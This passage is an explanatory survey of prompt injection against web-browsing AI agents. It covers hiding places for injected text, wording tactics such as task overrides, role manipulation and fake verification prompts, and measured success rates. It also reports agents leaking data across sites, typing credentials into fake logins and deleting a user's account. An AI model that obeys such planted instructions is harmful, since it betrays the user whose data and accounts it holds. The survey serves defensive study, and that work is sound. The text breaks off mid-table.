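# Prompt injection in web-browsing agents, and source logging and auditing as defences

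## How a browsing agent reads a page and why the page can instruct it

A browsing agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it open web pages and use what it reads to choose its next step. People use browsing agents to shop, fill in forms, manage accounts and gather information. Some are extensions in the user's own browser, some come with a browser built in, and some run on a company's servers. In *MUZZLE*, a study of attacks on web agents, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) point out that all these types feed text from the open web directly into the model that decides what happens next. Whoever writes that text can influence the decision. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction.

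In an invented example, a user asks an agent to compare household water filters and gives it their home address so that it can look up delivery costs. The agent can search, open pages and submit web forms. It reads 40 pages, 38 of which are harmless. Page 17 contains a hidden instruction to send the user's address to an outside site. Page 23 is a forum thread where someone has planted a comment praising one brand.

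### One cycle of the loop

The cycle starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions about the job and the available tools, and the user's request. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, joins the two and passes them to the model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent as a loop that takes the user's input and has the model produce either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names an action. The model has no network connection of its own, so to search for water filter reviews, it writes a tool call, and the harness runs the search and brings back the results.

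The model picks a page from those results with another tool call, and the harness fetches it. OpenAI's (2025) guide to Harmony, the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, specifies a browser tool with three commands. One searches, one opens a page at a given line and shows a set number of lines, and one finds exact text within a page. An agent with this tool may therefore receive only part of a page it opens.

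Websites normally send HTML, the code a browser uses to draw a page, and the harness often converts it before passing it to the model. The form in which the agent receives a page is called its page view. The four common page views are HTML itself, Markdown (plain text with light marks for headings and links), a screenshot, and the accessibility tree, an outline of labels, buttons and links that browsers keep for screen readers. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, shows an old version of Wikipedia's home page as HTML, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The HTML wraps every link in tags and attributes, while the tree gives each heading and link a short numbered line. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) reports that one text box on a form took more than 100 lines of HTML but two entries in the accessibility tree. A page can also be converted before it reaches the harness.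 Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* describes a service that fetches a site's HTML and converts it to Markdown for any agent that requests Markdown.

The page view affects how well the agent works. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 330 office tasks, such as ordering items and filtering lists. An accessibility tree used about 6,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, and HTML used about 56,700. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, at its high reasoning setting, completed 55.8% of the tasks with the tree and 73.3% with HTML. The small open model gpt-oss-20b did worse with HTML, completing 27.6% of the tasks, compared with 46.4% with the tree. Stronger models seem to benefit from the layout information in HTML, while weaker ones more often refer to page elements that do not exist.

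As models improve, developers have a reason to give them fuller page views. This carries a security risk, because HTML contains comments and other material that a human visitor never sees, but HTML also shows where a piece of text came from. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected injected text (words that someone has placed on a page for an AI system to read) from real websites and tested it on 13 models that had to summarise the pages. Across 5,200 trials, compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% where the page view kept the structure. Nearly all of the injected text was a blunt demand to drop the task at hand, so these results are weak evidence of what a careful attacker could achieve.

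The page view then enters the context window, the text that a model can take in at once, and the model produces its next action. It may click on an element by giving its number, fill in a field, run another search or write the final answer. Enomoto and colleagues treat this as a choice from a probability distribution, which in slightly shortened notation is

π(aₜ | I, oₜ, hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, I is the system prompt containing the task, oₜ is the current page, and hₜ is the history of earlier pages and actions. All three inputs are to the right of the bar, and the formula does not distinguish I, as a command, from oₜ, as material to work on. Whether the model treats them differently depends on its training.

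The model's input can also include pages the agent visited earlier. With accessibility trees, including the previous nine pages raised the input for GPT-5.1 from about 6,700 tokens to 39,000, and most models performed better with them. The text of page 17 may therefore still be in the model's context when the agent reaches page 25, or it may have been removed. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill its context window, so the system has to manage what stays in it.

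### One sequence of tokens

Developers try to tell the model where each message comes from. In the Harmony format, every message opens with a special marker and the name of a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). A fetched page arrives as a tool message, which the harness places after the call that requested it. OpenAI ranks the roles by authority and puts tool output last, so a fetched page is supposed to have less authority than any message from the other roles.

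However, the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation describes a conversation with roles as "still just a sequence of tokens". It gives the example of two chat models that different teams built from the same base model. The models use different markers for the user's turn, and each would perform far worse with the other's markers. A marker has an effect because the model was trained with it, and the effect is only as reliable as that training made it.

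Older software had a similar problem and solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Parameterised queries stop this by sending the command with blanks in it and supplying the values separately. The database's parser uses fixed rules to work out the command's structure before the database uses any values, so no value can change that structure.

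A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, without separating data from instructions, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges by someone who has fewer. An agent that holds a user's address and can submit forms fits this description well.

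Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, give some direct evidence of what goes wrong inside the model. They found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends mainly on how the text sounds. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker was present. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the marker alone determined the representation, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output. In all four models, it still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, while the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%.

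The same measure predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page, the command stayed the same but the framing around it varied. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least as user text to 70% when it registered most.

These were open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models could differ. Ye and colleagues also found that ordinary injections mostly failed, with success rates of 0% to 2% on every model in that test except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. The disagreement is over why models resist these injections. They may recognise which text comes from the page, in which case they should resist an attack in any wording, or they may have only learned what known attacks look like, in which case new wording may get through. Ye and colleagues argue for the second explanation,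 and their results support it for the models they probed.

Researchers can also test, without looking inside a model, whether it separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change in model design to keep the two apart, uses a test built on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part.

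### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model writes the hostile instruction, for example to get the developer's hidden system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in content the model has to read for its task, and the user is usually the victim. Page 17 is an example of indirect injection.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect injection. They built mock assistants that could search, read pages, handle email and store notes, and fed them prepared content. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, by having its browser sidebar read pages stored on their own machine, which kept hostile text off the public web. Planted instructions steered both the mock assistants and Bing Chat. Bing Chat blocked some text when a user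 typed it but not when it appeared in a page, and in most cases the effect of an injection lasted for the rest of the session. Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. Their demonstrations on systems of early 2023 showed that the attack was possible, but they did not report how often it succeeded.

What an attacker can gain depends on what the agent can do. Some agents click, buy and send, often through accounts where the user is already logged in. In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser maker Brave, reported that Perplexity's Comet browser passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a forum page, and a comment on that page made the agent act in the user's accounts. Perplexity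 issued fixes, but Brave later found that they did not fully remove the vulnerability.

A research agent searches, reads many pages and writes a report with citations. It may be unable to buy or send anything, in which case the main harm it can do is deliver a wrong report. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries and slanted answers, and saw it run further searches for evidence supporting what the injected text had told it to say. A reader may have no reason to doubt a wrong report with citations, so the error can be harder to notice than an unexpected purchase, which shows up on a bank statement.

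The water filter agent faces both risks. The order on page 17 is meant to make the agent take an action. The comment on page 23 is meant to distort the agent's report through instruction-free manipulation, giving a false impression of one brand without issuing a command. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would ignore the order on page 17. It would correctly read the comment on page 23 as data, but could still recommend the wrong filter.

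### Measures and records

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) when the agent received the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also received screenshots, a difference well within chance. On its legitimate tasks, the agent with the tree alone succeeded in only 13 of 104 runs, so attacks may have failed partly because the agent struggled to complete any task. Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chances. If attempts were independent, ten at 8.7% each would give about a 60% chance of at least one success.

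Two more measures describe detectors, the programs that look for attacks in page text. Recall is the share of attacked pages that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that it flags. Suppose a detector checks the 40 water filter pages and flags page 17 and two harmless ones. It has caught one of the two attacked pages, so its recall is 50%. It has flagged 2 of the 38 harmless pages, so its false-positive rate is only about 5%, but two of its three warnings are false.

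Three kinds of record help people work out afterwards what happened in a run. A source log lists every page the agent fetched, what it received and when. A snapshot is a stored copy of the exact content the agent received from a page. A trace is the full record of a run, including searches, pages, tool calls, intermediate notes and output. For the water filter run, the log would list all 40 pages. The snapshot of page 17 would preserve the hidden instruction even if the site's owner later deleted it. To do so, the snapshot must contain the page view the model was given, not just a picture of what a visitor sees. If the agent did send the address, the trace would contain the tool call that sent it.

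## Where injected text sits on a page and how it is worded

Whoever planted the instruction on page 17 of the water filter run needed it to reach the model and probably wanted ordinary visitors to overlook it. Where the text sits affects both, because each page view keeps some parts of a page and drops others. The table shows the usual pattern, but harnesses vary, and some clean up the HTML before passing it to the model.

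| Place | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Would a visitor see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comment in the code | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Metadata and structured data | Yes | Sometimes | Page title only | No | Page title only |
| Alt text of an image | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Text hidden by styling | Yes | Usually | Depends on the method | No | No |
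| Visible text, including user comments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words inside an image | No | No | No | Yes | Usually |

### Places on the page

A web server sends a few lines of technical information, called HTTP headers, before each page. Browsers act on them without displaying them. A model receives them only if its harness passes on the server's raw response, so headers are a poor place to attack most browsing agents. Khodayari and colleagues still found 7,887 injections in headers, about half of all the injections they collected. Most were in made-up header fields with names addressed to AI systems in general. A site owner can set such a field once and the server will send it with every page, so headers suit owners who want to deter scrapers, the programs that copy pages in bulk.

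A page's HTML has several parts that browsers never display. Programmers leave comments in the code as notes to one another. Metadata gives search engines and link previews a title and a short description, and structured data gives them labelled fields, such as a product's name and price. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,996 injections in structured data, 675 in comments and 221 in metadata. An agent that reads unfiltered HTML gets all of these. Markdown converters normally drop comments, though some keep the title and description. Alt text, which describes an image for blind users, is kept in both Markdown and the accessibility tree.

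Attackers can also write ordinary page text and hide it with styling. The most common methods in the same survey were matching the text's colour to the background (2,397 cases), covering it with another element (1,860), placing it outside the visible area (1,802) and shrinking it to a pixel or less (1,358). Attackers often combined several methods. A converter that ignores styling turns hidden text into a normal paragraph of Markdown, with no sign that visitors could not see it. The accessibility tree is less predictable. Browsers leave out elements whose display is switched off, since a screen reader should skip them too, but they generally keep text that is tiny, transparent or the same colour as its background.

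The team loaded the pages again in January 2026, three months after the crawl, to find out how much of the text was hidden. Of 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, 1,583 were gone and 86 were on pages that would not load. Styling hid 92% of the remaining 2,939. That figure may be a little high, because the colour test counts text as hidden if its contrast ratio is below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum, and many people can read text slightly below that ratio.

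Visible text reaches the model in every page view, and an attacker may not need control of the site to plant it. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Web* that an attacker can post a comment or review, or place an advertisement. Few people read a long forum thread to the end, but an agent may read all of it. The team also put instructions into images, which reach only agents that look at screenshots. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which the attacker influenced what an agent bought by altering a product photo too slightly for people to notice. A search for suspicious words would not detect such a change.

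Some injected text becomes readable only after the page loads. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found a script that decoded its text and added it to the page after a delay, so that security scanners would finish first. An agent that drives a full browser could receive the decoded text, while a harness that only downloads the HTML would get the script with the text still encoded.

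### Ways of wording it

The most direct wording is a task override, in which the attacker tells the model to drop its earlier instructions and do something else. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, 99% take this form, and 43% add language meant to lift the model's restrictions.

Attackers often claim authority as well. They may present the text as a message from the user, a note from the developer or a system alert, or give the model a new identity with different rules. This may work because, as Ye and colleagues found, a model's representation of the speaker depends mainly on how the text sounds. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort a collection of injections into 24 types. The most common is role manipulation, which redefines what the agent is supposed to be and accounts for 9,672 of 38,675 attacked pages.

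Chen and colleagues extended an earlier list of types, and their additions include three that they often saw on real sites: preference overrides (2,191 pages), fake verification requests (788) and fake policy updates (197). In a fake verification request, the attacker presents an instruction as a check that the agent must complete before continuing. Agents meet many genuine notices like this, such as cookie banners and login checks, and must respond to some of them to finish the job, so a blanket rule against obeying notices would break many ordinary tasks.

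Shapira and colleagues worded their injected instructions as tips for doing the user's task better rather than as commands, a method they call task-aligned injection. They built a travel site with a comment section and asked agents to do ordinary tasks there, such as summarising a page. One comment promised a fuller summary to anyone who joined a video meeting. Do Browser, an agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser, joined with the camera and microphone on. Another comment posed as a notice that the page was out of date, and OpenAI's Operator left for a different site. Genuine pages often link to newer versions of themselves, and following the link is often right, so it is hard to write a rule against this wording. The team reports success rates of 80% to 100%, but these come from its own test site and from models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Current models may resist these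 attacks better.

Attackers can also disguise the text. Unit 42 saw invisible characters between letters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, encoded text, sentences split across several page elements, and one command repeated in several languages. These tricks defeat simple keyword filters, but a capable model can often still read the text. They were rare. Multilingual commands made up 2.1% of the wording methods the team recorded, and split text and garbled text made up 1.8% each.

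Social engineering was the largest category, at 85.2%. Unit 42 applies the label broadly, even to a hidden demand to print one word five million times, so the figure is not evidence that subtle persuasion is common.

### Injections in a crawl of the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That portion covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one site). They collected known injection phrases from research papers and industry reports, then substituted alternative words to produce 3,963 search phrases. They also used Shodan and Censys, which scan internet-connected servers directly and can find ones that no page links to.

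The search produced 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected them and cross-checked samples of each other's work. They accepted matches in headers automatically, because such phrases are very unlikely to appear there for any other reason. They confirmed 15,387 injections. Fewer than half of the Common Crawl matches were confirmed, which suggests how many false alarms a plain keyword filter would raise. The confirmed Common Crawl injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

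Most of the injected text is copied. The team grouped injections with similar wording into 363 templates, and 54 of these cover 95% of all cases. The most common, with 3,504 copies, tells the model to return random numbers. About 70% of the injections are in parts of the page that browsers never draw, and text hidden by styling brings the hidden share to 87%. Injections also tend to stay up for a long time. When the Internet Archive had a copy of a page from a year earlier, that copy already contained an injection 66% of the time.

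The reviewers labelled each injection by its apparent aim, sometimes with more than one label:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or spoiling its output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 |
| No clear purpose beyond the override | 2,632 |
| Improving the reputation of a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

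Many of these injections are defensive. For instance, a company can add an instruction to a job advert telling any AI to include a certain phrase in its application. An applicant who sends in the phrase has probably used a bot. Some disruptive injections also seem defensive. Khodayari and colleagues class a demand for nonsense output as offensive, but some site owners put the same demand next to a notice about AI training, apparently to make the page useless to scrapers.

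Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. People who post content such as job adverts on someone else's platform wrote 18%, and under 2% came from comments and other user posts. An attack like the one on page 17, which aims to steal a user's address, is very unusual in this sample.

For the summarising trials described earlier, Khodayari and colleagues used 100 of these injections, each in four forms. Averaged over all 13 models, compliance was 3.9% with plain text, 1.1% with either HTML or a structured outline of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the server's raw response. The team's explanation is that HTML and the outline preserve signs that a passage is hidden or out of place, while plain text makes it look like any other sentence.

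Part of the gap arose because about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones ended in errors when the page was too long for the model's context window. Excluding those runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so the difference from plain text mostly remains. The difference could even be understated, because plain text contains no headers and normally no code comments. A sampled injection from either place would not have reached the model in a plain-text run, but the trial would still have counted as a failed attack.

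The survey's keyword search relied largely on phrases for overriding instructions, so it would mostly find overrides. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how attackers in general word their text. The search misses disguised wording, most text in other languages, words inside images and polite suggestions with no telltale phrase. Common Crawl does not log in to sites, and it would not catch cloaking, where a site serves the injection only to AI agents. For these reasons, the team treats its counts as a lower bound.

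### Injections that a working agent met

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, started with pages that a browser agent in commercial use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. An AI classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them as possible attacks. The team added as many as 3,000 pages a day that matched a list of text patterns, bringing the total to 1.15 million candidates.

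After removing duplicates, the team had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge twice whether each page contained an instruction that tried to redirect an agent from its task. The team kept the 58,036 pages (5.3%) that received at least four yes votes out of six. Another model then replaced names, brands and other private details around each injection but left the injection unchanged. The team paired every attacked page with a clean copy and discarded pages that failed further checks. The final collection has 32,187 pairs based on these real injections. Another 6,488 come from the original *BrowseSafe*, whose attacks were synthetic and covered only 11 types.

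*BrowseSafe++* looks very different from the crawl. It distinguishes 18 placements, but 90% of its injections are in five: ordinary paragraphs, user posts, shared documents, messages and material on code-hosting sites. Only 246 pages have the injection in an HTML comment. Injections that tell the model to ignore its previous instructions appear on 11% of pages. The aims are also more worrying, as 43% of injections are meant to trigger an unauthorised action and 18% to extract data.

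In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, and the injection is usually in English. Russian, for example, appears on 3,210 pages but in only 708 injections. Attackers apparently see little need to translate, since most models read both languages.

Part of the difference between the two collections is probably real, because people send agents to forums, shared documents and their own email, much of which a public crawler cannot reach. But the methods also add to the difference. Chen and colleagues required every injection to appear in all four page views. If one did not, they tried another part of the page, and they dropped the pair after three failures. A header or a code comment would normally fail that test, so the placement counts partly reflect how the team built the benchmark.

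The collection has other limits. It includes only injections that the classifier or the text patterns caught, so the most carefully disguised attacks are likely to be missing. Indeed, Chen and colleagues label 96% of the injections as explicit in style and only 1% as stealthy. Models rather than people confirmed the injections, and a web page that shares a role-play prompt for others to copy could look much like role manipulation. All the pages come from users of one agent. Because the sample starts from pages already under suspicion, it cannot show how often an agent meets an injection in normal use.

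The mix of attacks is also changing. Role manipulation rose from 21% of distinct real injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. During 2026 the team saw 133 new combinations of type, placement and goal. Replayed unchanged against seven agents, the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, but versions revised after each failure did far better.

### Attacks on live sites in 2026

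Google searched Common Crawl for popular injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place in the document, and had people check what was left. Most of the results were pranks, requests to add context to summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep agents away. One site led AI readers to a page that streams endless text. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude and looked like experiments. Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from a very small base.

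Unit 42 found more serious intentions in data from its own security products. Attempts to make an agent destroy data made up 14.2% of the cases. The most elaborate page was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, with 24 separate injection attempts hidden in different ways, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-review system. It also found that 37.8% of injections were in plainly visible text, often in places where few people look, such as page footers. That share is far higher than in the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues, but a security company's data lean towards sites that its products already had reason to examine.

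Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two further campaigns. In one, the attacker set up fake documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error would find it. Structured data and off-screen text presented a $3 licence as the way to fix the error. The visible page offered human developers the same purchase. The attacker had ten linked code repositories leading to similar sites. One of those sites, a fake running blog, is also among the Unit 42 cases, so the two reports overlap and their cases cannot be added together to count separate attackers.

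Zscaler tested the payment page on an agent that could browse and make payments. The agent had no spending limit, but no real money was involved. It paid when running on 4 of the 26 models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. It is unclear whether any agent outside the test has paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam asked for, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier schemes.

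The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden instructions directed AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites they would trust. No model accepted the fake site when the real DeBank site was also provided. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page.

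## How an injection takes over an agent's actions

When the water filter agent opens page 17, the user's home address is already in its context, and the agent can submit web forms. The page's hidden instruction is to send the address to an outside site. For the attack to work, the model has to adopt this goal, and the agent then has to succeed in sending the address.

### From reading to harm

If the model treats the instruction on page 17 as part of the job, its next tool call will serve the attacker, and the harness will run it like any other. A form that sends an address to an unknown site looks much like one that asks a shop for delivery costs, and the agent needs the shop's form to do its work. The agent can then continue to page 18 and finish the comparison, so the user may get a normal report and never learn of the leak.

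An agent that can only search and read can still leak data, because it doesn't need to submit a form. It can open a web address that has the data written into it, and the attacker's server receives the data as soon as the harness requests the page. It can also put such an address in its report as a link, which sends the data when the user clicks it.

Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes a test of this kind of leak by researchers at Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg. Their agent could search both the web and a company's internal files. A blog post contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up a secret in those files and send it to an outside server using the agent's ordinary web search tool. The team tried 1,068 variants of the attack on each model. Some models followed the instructions consistently,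 while others resisted nearly every variant. Larger models were not reliably safer, which suggests training matters more than size.

A model can also adopt an attacker's goal but fail to carry it out. Syros and colleagues counted the two outcomes separately using MUZZLE, a program that attacks agents inside a closed network of working web applications, including a forum, a classified-ads site and a code-hosting site. MUZZLE first lets the target agent do an ordinary task and records which parts of each page the agent uses. It then picks a promising spot where any user could add text, writes an injection for it and runs the agent again. If the attack fails, it analyses the run and tries new wording or a new spot. Injections worked best in replies to posts, listings and reported issues.

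With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the team ran 11 combinations of site and goal five times each. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and completed it in 18. GPT-4o often started a deletion, then abandoned it and returned to the user's task. GPT-4.1 was more likely to finish, and deleted the user's forum account in four of five runs, compared with one of five for GPT-4o. The agent's design also mattered. In Agent-E, one model plans and another operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it could not detect that an injection had taken over the browser model.

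In one run, an agent assigned to manage issues on the code-hosting site signed in to the forum with stored credentials and deleted the user's account there, although the task did not involve the forum. All 44 attacks MUZZLE completed took place in the test network, on models that are now old.

### Fake login pages

GPT-4o hesitated when an injection contained a direct instruction to hand over a password. When the injection presented a fake login page as a verification step in the task, the agent typed in the username and password in four runs out of five.

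Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an attack on this idea in *LoginTrap*. They copied 80 real web pages to a local server and added a pop-up to each that made logging in seem necessary to continue. A program wrote the message to suit the page, without knowing what the user had asked for. The agents received made-up personal data and 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding a detail on the page. On average across four models, the agents clicked the fake login in 93% of tasks and entered the data in 86%.

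The models differed mainly in what they did after the click. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most likely to go on and fill in the form, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often stopped early or returned to the original task. Guo and colleagues suggest that a stronger tendency to complete actions makes the attack worse. The attacker in their study controls the entire page, as in ordinary phishing, which makes the attack easier than if they could only leave a comment on someone else's site.

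### How an agent undoes the same-origin policy

The address in the water filter run came from the user's own request. An agent running in the user's browser may also have access to their email, bank and work accounts, where it weakens one of the web's main protections.

Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, the rule that one site cannot read another's data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page w as

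o(w) = (scheme, host name, port)

A script running on one page can read data from another only if both pages have the same scheme (normally http or https), host and port (usually left at its default). A script on a shop's page therefore cannot read the email open in the next tab.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop a person who chooses to copy an account number from a bank's page into a shop's form. An agent can do the same. It can read the bank's page, keep the text in its history and later type it into the shop's form, without any script crossing between origins. If the shop's page contains an injection that the agent obeys, the injected text works like a script with access to everything the agent has seen. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) similarly argues that each website and the agent's conversation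 should be separate zones of trust, but that data flows between them without adequate controls.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven products handle this. In January and February 2026, they built test sites and asked each agent to summarise pages, answer questions and fill in text boxes. Some pages contained a frame, which displays a page from another site and is often used for advertisements. They also asked each agent to follow whatever instructions a page gave, as a crude substitute for an injection.

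| Product | Read a frame from another site? | Typed text when the user asked? | Typed text when the page asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, normal mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
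| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An agent that can read a frame from another site and type into the page around it can carry data between the two. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one attack, an outer page stole text from a frame inside it, and in the other, a frame stole text from the page around it. The second is more worrying because sites with private data usually stop other sites from framing them, but many of them show advertisements in frames.

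Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the same combination of abilities, though the researchers had no working injection for them and did not try to develop one. On these products, the barrier between sites is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. The same abilities would let an attacker act on another site as well as read it, for example by having the agent submit a form there. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page or frame, and both it and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords displayed as dots.

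Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. Perplexity had also declined the report by the time the University of Washington publicised the study, and Anthropic and Firefox had not replied. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise people to avoid these browsers for now. Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among the seven studied, funded part of the research through gifts.

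Wang and colleagues then measured how often such thefts succeed. In each run, the user has the agent handle private information on one site, such as a bank or an airline, and then gives it an unrelated task on another site, where an injection asks for that information. They used mock versions of ten kinds of private site and five kinds of public site, and counted a theft only if the agent wrote out exactly the data the attacker wanted. Their results add up to 99 successful thefts in 150 runs on Atlas with GPT-5.5 and 92 in 150 on Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comet's refusal of the crude request in the Washington study evidently did not predict how it would respond to a better one.

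The injection's success depended on where it was placed. On Atlas, it worked in 29 of 30 runs on an imitation Google Form but in only 12 of 30 on an imitation GitHub page. People expect a form to ask for personal details, and models may have learned to expect it too.

Data can also leak from one site to another without an attack. Wang and colleagues put a private page in a frame on a public one and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise everything on the page and write the summary into a text box. BrowserOS copied private data into the public page in every run. When it visited the two pages one after the other, with no frame and no injection, it leaked nothing. *AgentTell* (2026) examines a subtler leak, in which an agent's choices on one site reveal something it saw on another, even though no script breaks the same-origin policy.

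### The BioShocking test

LayerX tested six products in a demonstration it calls BioShocking, after a video game whose hero has been brainwashed into obeying a phrase. LayerX sells browser security software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI browsers are unsafe. Akamai bought the company that July for about $205 million (Akamai, 2026).

In the test, a user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, so the agent learns that normal rules do not apply. The puzzle's last step sends the agent to the user's code repository at work, where it copies login credentials and gives them to the page. Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome all followed this step. The credentials were in a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared.

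LayerX says the agents stopped treating their surroundings as real and dropped their safety rules. A simpler explanation is that each step looked like part of the user's task, much like the task-aligned comments that Shapira and colleagues posted on their travel site. LayerX describes no comparison with an ordinary puzzle, which would have helped show which explanation is right. It also gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on these products but not how often.

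LayerX notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. By its account, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic's patch failed. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. Mascellino (2026) also asked the companies for comment, but the article, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, includes only LayerX's version of their responses.

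OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its AI-generated summary credits the technique jointly to LayerX and the University of Washington, although they ran separate studies of different attacks. Neither study had a victim, as the researchers attacked their own accounts and test pages. The work on MUZZLE, LoginTrap and the same-origin benchmark was done the same way.

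Unit 42 and Zscaler found that criminals put injections on live sites, but neither company confirmed that one had harmed a user. This is weak reassurance, because someone whose agent leaked an address in a single request and then delivered a normal report would see nothing wrong.

### Success rates when the attacker can try again

An attacker whose first injection fails can write another. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of such retries with BrowseSafe-Adapt, a program that starts from injections in their collection. Each case combines a page, an ordinary user task and an attacker's goal, in a sandbox with made-up files, messages and private data. If the original injection fails, one model reviews the run to find out why, and another rewrites the injection. The program then resets the sandbox and tries again, making up to 64 attempts in all. It can change the injection's wording, format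 and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

The team ran 1,024 tasks against seven agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. Its last two columns break down the post-revision results by the attacker's goal.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change files, messages or other state |
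|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
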